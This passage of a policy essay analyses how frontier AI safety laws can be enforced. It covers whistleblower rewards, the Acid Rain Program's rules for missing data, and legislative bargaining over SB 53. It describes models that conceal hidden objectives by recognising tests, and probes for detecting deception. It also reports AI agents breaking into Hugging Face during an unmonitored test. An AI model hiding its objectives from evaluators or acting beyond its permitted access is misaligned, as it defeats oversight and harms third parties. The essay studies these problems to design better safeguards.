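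### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector could. An OpenAI team, for example, knew of one weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. California and Illinois protect employees who report such dangers, and employees in Illinois can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state's act offers a financial reward for reporting.

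Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where such rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But legal protection without a reward seems to leave employees with more to lose than to gain by speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower, that person reported having been fired, pushed into resigning or moved to significantly different work.

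Speaking out can be very costly for an AI company's employee. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares if she lost her job, and that reporting a breach creates a 30% chance of losing it. Her expected loss is $600,000. If California paid her 30% of a $1 million fine, she would receive at most $300,000, and only if the state won. The same share of a $900 million European fine would be $270 million. Rewards could therefore be a powerful incentive in Europe but a weak one in California, unless California raised its fines. They could also attract speculative complaints that a small office would have to sort through, and tempt employees to go to the authorities before letting the company try to fix the problem.

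The EU protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. This protection is of doubtful value to an engineer in San Francisco, because European courts can do little about a dismissal there. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but does not mention foreign regulators.

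The office's separate complaints tool is for people outside the developer. The AI Act gives companies that build products on another firm's model the right to complain about that firm, provided they set out the facts and the rules they believe it broke. These companies may notice missing documents or a model that behaves badly, but they can't see how the developer uses its own models. The office depends on employees and its own investigations to find that out.

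### What tests of a model can't establish

Even an honest auditor with a cooperative developer can't verify every safety claim. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during a test produces the same record as a model that doesn't have one.

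Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and suppose a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden objective would fail half the time, one pass lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would recognise every test and behave well, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many tests the model passes.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to check a law's safety claims and the access independent evaluators normally have. They examined 21 laws and policies, and judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. They rated SB 53 worse because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require a kind of access that outside evaluators don't yet have at any significant scale. Their ratings involve considerable judgement. SB 53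 mostly requires developers to describe and follow their own procedures, and an auditor can check much of that from records.

The argument also applies only to some claims. Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, and they are often adequate for measuring bias or narrow abilities. Auditors can largely establish from logs and interviews whether a developer ran a promised test, monitored its agents or restricted access to its weights.

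To detect hidden objectives and deception, Seth and Sankarapu recommend adding evidence from inside the model. One method, the linear probe, is a simple statistical test for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that error rate could overwhelm an auditor, because if 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the question alone. The methods also require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which current laws don't guarantee to independent evaluators.

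## Writing duties that are costly or impossible to skip

Auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers raise the chance that an authority learns of a breach. A legislature can also write a duty so that neglecting it costs the firm money even when nobody is checking. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles, 2022) argues that the design of a rule affects compliance more than anything enforcers do later. Giles ran the EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, so she had little reason to play down the importance of enforcement.

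Giles reports that the rate of serious violations is 25% or more under most American environmental rules, and that for many rules the EPA does not know the rate. When she asked people in the field to guess, including some who had spent their careers in it, the most common answer was 5% to 10%. *Constructing Environmental Compliance*, Ho and Honigsberg's discussion of her book, cites random EPA checks that support her. Nearly half of ethylene oxide manufacturers, for instance, were violating the Clean Air Act, though that figure is old.

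Her best evidence comes from two rules that covered the same coal-fired power stations. Compliance with the Acid Rain Program was above 99%, while more than 70% of the largest coal-fired companies were in serious violation of New Source Review, which requires modern pollution controls on new and substantially upgraded plants. The companies' general attitude to the law can't explain that difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules' design, because the rules also demanded different things. A company could meet the Acid Rain Program by buying permits, whereas New Source Review could force it to install expensive equipment.

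Giles also points out that a few enforcers can't police millions of facilities. This is less of a problem in AI, where a regulator could in principle visit every frontier developer each year. But its staff would still struggle to judge the quality of what they found, so they too would benefit from rules that are easy to check.

### The Acid Rain Program

Congress ordered the program to cut sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that was making rain acidic and damaging forests and lakes. It began in 1995 and works as follows:

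1. The government caps total emissions and issues allowances, each of which permits one ton. Companies can trade them.
2. Each plant measures its sulphur dioxide continuously.
3. Every quarter, the company files its readings electronically. Software flags gaps and inconsistencies, and EPA staff compare companies with one another without leaving Washington.
4. If a monitor fails, the company must fill the gap with a substitute figure, which usually overstates its emissions.
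5. At the end of the year, the company must hold an allowance for every ton.
6. If it falls short, it owes a penalty for each excess ton without waiting for a demand. The rate for 2025 was $5,053, according to the Federal Register (2025). Under the EPA's *Part 77—Excess Emissions* (2015), the agency also deducts allowances to make up for the excess.

The rule on missing readings is the most useful part for AI law. Under eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the figure substituted for a missing reading gets worse for the company as its monitor becomes less reliable.

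| Share of time the monitor works | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | A figure higher than 90% of the last 720 valid hourly readings, or the average if that is greater |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | A figure higher than 95% of those readings, or the average if that is greater |
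| 80% to 90% | The highest of those readings | The highest of those readings |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce | The highest concentration the plant could produce |

A company loses almost nothing from a brief, genuine breakdown, but if its monitor keeps failing, it has to fill the gaps with worst-case figures. A plant with sulphur-removal equipment may use a lower figure, but only if the company can show that the equipment was working. The agencies that ran the county air monitors described earlier were under the opposite rule, since they lost very little when readings were missing.

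Suppose a plant normally emits two tons of sulphur dioxide an hour and could emit ten at most (invented figures). If its monitor works less than 80% of the time, every missing hour counts as ten tons, so the company needs eight extra allowances for each one. At the price of $860.07 recorded in the EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2006), each missing hour would cost about $6,900. Buying the allowances would still have been cheaper than paying the penalty, which is at least $2,000 a ton before inflation. The EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021) reports that the substitute values most likely to overstate emissions made up 0.2% or less of the sulphur dioxide data, so companies evidently kept their monitors running.

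But the rule works only while allowances are valuable. The price had fallen to one cent in the EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025), and the EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) drew no bids. At one cent, the same hour of missing data costs eight cents. Companies may have other reasons to maintain their monitors, but an unfavourable assumption deters them from leaving gaps in their data only while the assumed result is expensive.

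California's similar programme, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), did worse. It had continuous monitors, electronic reports and strict substitute figures for missing data, but no automatic penalties. Its polluters also varied too much for a single method of calculating emissions. The state ended up auditing every facility every year and bringing slow enforcement cases, some of which ran well into the next compliance period. AI developers are probably more like RECLAIM's mixed group than like the power stations, and no instrument measures catastrophic risk as monitors measure emissions. An AI law can attach automatic consequences only to things that somebody can count, such as missing test results or hours for which an agent's activity log is blank.

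### Options for AI law

American water law makes any discharge without a permit illegal. Every municipal sewage plant therefore needed a permit that set limits on its discharge, and had to test that discharge and report the results. Officials didn't have to prove that a plant without a permit had harmed the river. A little over 20 years after the 1972 law, 99% of the country's 16,024 plants met the required standard of treatment, helped by about $61 billion of federal money. An AI law could similarly ban the release of a model until the developer files proof that it ran the tests it promised. New York's register already makes a filing a condition of operating in the state, but the filing covers ownership and contacts, not safety tests. The main weakness of such a ban is that it wouldn't cover a model the developer uses for months without releasing it. Officials would also have to read the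 proof, or developers would learn to file whatever gets accepted.

A rule can sometimes make a breach physically impossible. By 2016, 17 people in the United States had died since 2000 after accidentally drinking the weedkiller paraquat, which someone had illegally poured into a drinks container. Warnings had not prevented these deaths, so the EPA ordered manufacturers that year to sell ordinary-sized containers that release the chemical only into application equipment. The equivalent for AI would be software that blocks a model from running on the company's servers until staff have recorded the required test results. This would be weaker protection, because a developer controls its own software and can switch off the lock more easily than a farmer can redesign a paraquat container.

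A law could adapt the Acid Rain Program's treatment of missing data by presuming against AI developers that lack evidence. If a developer had no test results for a dangerous ability, the law would presume that its model has that ability, and the developer would have to apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for such a model. If it had no record of what an agent did during some period, the law would count that period as unmonitored. The developer could rebut either presumption by producing the evidence. As with sulphur, the presumption works only if its consequences are burdensome, so it would have little effect on a developer whose framework prescribes weak safeguards.

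Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, but an executive who certifies a false statement may be punished personally. Sewage plants report their discharges under penalty of perjury. About 8,000 facilities must certify their greenhouse gas reports as true, accurate and complete, and Giles puts compliance with that programme at 98%. Certification doesn't fully explain that rate, since the EPA's website also rejects incomplete reports and the agency looks for facilities that have not filed. For AI, a named executive could certify that the company ran each test on a list and that the summary includes every serious problem staff found. But an executive can truthfully certify a poor assessment, and may prefer not to ask about its quality.

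Fines can grow with the length of the breach or the size of the firm. The penalty for sulphur dioxide rises with every excess ton. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused certain harms or an imminent risk to public safety. For a model trained with $200 million of computation, the fines would be up to $20 million and then $60 million. Such fines rise with developers' spending on computation, whereas a fixed $1 million fine matters less as developers grow. A daily fine needs a clear start date for the breach, which most filing duties provide but a duty to keep model weights secure doesn't.

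Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check on developers. American nuclear operators have had to carry liability insurance since the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Suppose a law required a developer to buy $1 billion of cover, and the insurer put the yearly chance of a total loss at 1%. The premium would be at least $10 million. If a good assessment of internal use reduced that chance to 0.4%, the premium could fall by $6 million. That is more than the $5 million cost of the assessment in the earlier example, so the developer would do the work without a regulator asking for it. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. An insurer that can't tell a good assessment from a bad one would give the same discount for both. Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit, and the Price–Anderson Act caps what the nuclear industry must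 pay.

The easiest option is to require developers to list every change to a safety framework. SB 53 requires a justification but no list, and Zhu found that developers' own accounts often leave out weakened commitments. A better rule would require a marked-up copy showing each addition and deletion. It could also keep a commitment legally in force until the developer lists its removal. Software can compare two versions in seconds, so an omitted change would be easy to prove. The rule would not stop a developer from openly weakening its framework, and it might encourage developers to write commitments so vague that they never need to change them.

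### Redesigning the assessment of internal use

In the earlier example, assessing the risks of internal use costs $5 million, more than the $1 million fine for neglecting it. A developer that skipped the work would probably send the state office a summary with no substance, because the office would notice a blank form.

The next table compares four versions of the duty, using further invented figures:

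- A proper assessment takes ten days, while a hollow one costs $200,000 and takes no time.
- The office acts on 90% of missing assessments but only 5% of hollow ones. If the law lists what an assessment must contain and someone checks, the office catches 30% of the hollow ones.
- The daily fine is $50,000 and keeps running until the developer does a proper assessment. A developer that the office catches after a year therefore pays $18.25 million in fines and then the $5 million as well.
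- Under a condition on use, the developer may not put the model to work internally until it has filed the assessment. Using the model is worth $1 million a day. A developer caught with a hollow assessment loses 60 days of use and must then do the work properly.

The figures are the developer's expected costs over a year, in millions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Single $1 million fine | Daily fine | Daily fine and required contents | Condition on use and required contents |
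|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess properly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| File nothing | 0.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 365 |
| File a hollow summary | 0.25 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 22.7 |

The daily fine makes filing nothing very expensive, but on its own it leaves a hollow summary as the cheapest choice. A proper assessment becomes the cheapest once the office catches more than about 21% of hollow summaries. With the single $1 million fine, no detection rate is high enough to make a proper assessment the cheapest choice. The daily fine therefore makes better checking worthwhile, and the list of required contents gives the office something to check against.

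The condition on use has a stronger effect because the developer wants to use the model. In the table, a developer that files nothing and obeys the law by not using the model forgoes $365 million of work. It could use the model secretly, but many of its engineers would then know they were working with a model the law barred them from using. That is much simpler to report to the authorities than a suspicion that an assessment was superficial.

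A redesigned duty could combine several of the options:

1. The developer files an assessment before it starts using a new model for internal work, and again every three months.
2. The form asks for facts that someone can check, such as the disclosures Charnock and colleagues propose, what systems the developer's agents can reach, and what share of their activity the company monitors.
3. A blank answer counts as the worst answer. If the developer has no monitoring records for a group of agents, for example, the form records their monitoring as zero.
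4. A named executive certifies the answers.
5. A daily fine runs from the due date until the developer files an assessment with all the required contents.

Legislators could attach the condition to an existing requirement in SB 53. Developers must describe in their framework how they review their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", according to the Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 53*. At present, each developer decides what that review involves.

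The condition would have to exempt testing, since a developer can't assess a model without running it. That exemption would be risky, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The law would therefore need separate minimum requirements for tests of dangerous abilities, including monitoring and a closed network. OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on that test, so it would have had to enter zero for monitoring on the form. Since the test was of hacking ability, an official who saw that entry would have had good reason to contact the company.

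### Cost, delay and effort that moves elsewhere

Delay is the most serious practical drawback. A proper assessment in the example costs $5 million to carry out and another $10 million in lost use, so the condition on use triples its cost. It also gives the developer a reason to rush. If the suspension for a hollow filing lasted 30 days instead of 60, the expected cost of cheating would be $13.7 million, less than the $15 million for an honest assessment. A legislature could reduce the cost to honest developers by allowing limited, closely monitored use during the assessment.

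In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised related complaints about SB 53. They called quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments unnecessary, said that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The complaint about paperwork errors is fair, and a law can treat a missing field more leniently than a missing assessment, as the Acid Rain Program does with a short gap in the data. A general right to correct violations would do much more damage, because a developer could skip the $5 million assessment and do it only if the office objected. If the chance of that were 5%, the expected cost of skipping would be $250,000. Even a $900 million fine would make no difference, because the developer would do the assessment before any fine applied.

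Engineers who spend more time on a redesigned assessment may spend less on another duty that nobody checks, such as monitoring models after release. Sewage permits illustrate a similar risk. They applied to what came out of treatment plants, and organic pollution from the plants fell by 45% even though they handled 35% more sewage. But raw sewage and contaminated stormwater that escaped before reaching a plant remained a serious problem, and the EPA eventually sued nearly every large American city over such discharges. The permits were still worth having, since oxygen levels improved in 69% of the river stretches studied. Legislators should expect some neglect to shift to other duties, and should start with the duties whose neglect could do the most harm.

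### When a weak safety standard backfires

A minimum standard can also make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The developer brings the model to safety level *a* at a cost of *a*², and the specialist then raises it to a final level *b* at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². In the simplest example, the product earns revenue equal to *b*, which the two companies share.

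If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, for example, each gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, and stops when the next improvement would cost more than it brings in. The developer stops at a safety level of 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer realises that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 regardless, so it spends nothing on safety. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, so final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

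| Minimum standard | Developer's level | Final level | Developer keeps | Specialist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fall is small in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the model, some standard on the specialist alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, unless one company takes all of it. A standard can't backfire if it is at or above the level that the companies would reach without regulation.

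Standards for both companies can leave everyone better off, as the last row of the table shows. Both companies would like to promise each other more safety work, because each shares in the revenue from the other's effort. But without a law, the specialist does better by breaking its promise once the developer has done its part. Regulation makes both promises credible, which may help explain why some AI companies have asked for it.

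The result is a good argument against regulating only the businesses that use AI models and not the developers. It doesn't count against SB 53 or Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which put their safety duties on the developer. In the model, both companies always meet the standard or withdraw from the market, so it leaves out the main problem of compliance triage. It also assumes that safer products earn more, which is doubtful for protection against catastrophes.

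### What legislatures have been willing to pass

Legislators largely removed the provisions that would have made neglect most costly. The committee's analysis of *SB 53*, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists what the bill's author gave up to satisfy opponents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, finds the same tendency in other states.

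| Provision | Where legislators proposed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that are too dangerous | SB 1047; an early version of New York's RAISE Act | Newsom vetoed SB 1047; New York removed the ban |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it |
| Independent audits or evaluations | SB 1047; earlier versions of SB 53 and RAISE | California and New York removed them; Illinois adopted audits |
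| Larger fines | $10 million in SB 53; $10 million, then $30 million, in RAISE | Both states cut the maximum for a first violation to $1 million; New York's is $3 million for later ones |
| Public disclosure of internal-use assessments | An earlier version of SB 53 | California receives confidential summaries instead |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | An earlier version of SB 53 | California removed it |

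Each of the changes to SB 53 in the table lowered the expected sanction. Smaller fines did so directly. Without audits, public assessments or protections for contractors, fewer people can detect a breach and report it. Bargaining over the burden on developers had roughly the effect of making the law's most important duties the easiest to neglect, though California's legislature probably did not intend this.

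CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because bills in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards its narrower text. It also notes that many of the frameworks don't require a company to put a senior person in charge of safety, which may reflect legislators' reluctance to impose personal accountability. Legislators could resist executive certification for the same reason.

Some of the record is encouraging. Illinois kept its audits after California and New York had dropped theirs. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for "severe consequences for bad actors" and objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. CSIS followed events only to June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during testing, and Newsom has announced work on mandatory safety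 standards.

A duty to list every change to a framework probably has the best chance of passing, because it costs almost nothing and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions. A ban on release has failed twice. The daily fine's chances are somewhere in between, and New York set a precedent by charging $1,000 a day for a late registration form. At that rate, a developer without an assessment of internal use would pay $365,000 a year, so legislators would have to set a much higher fine to deter a company that stood to save $5 million.
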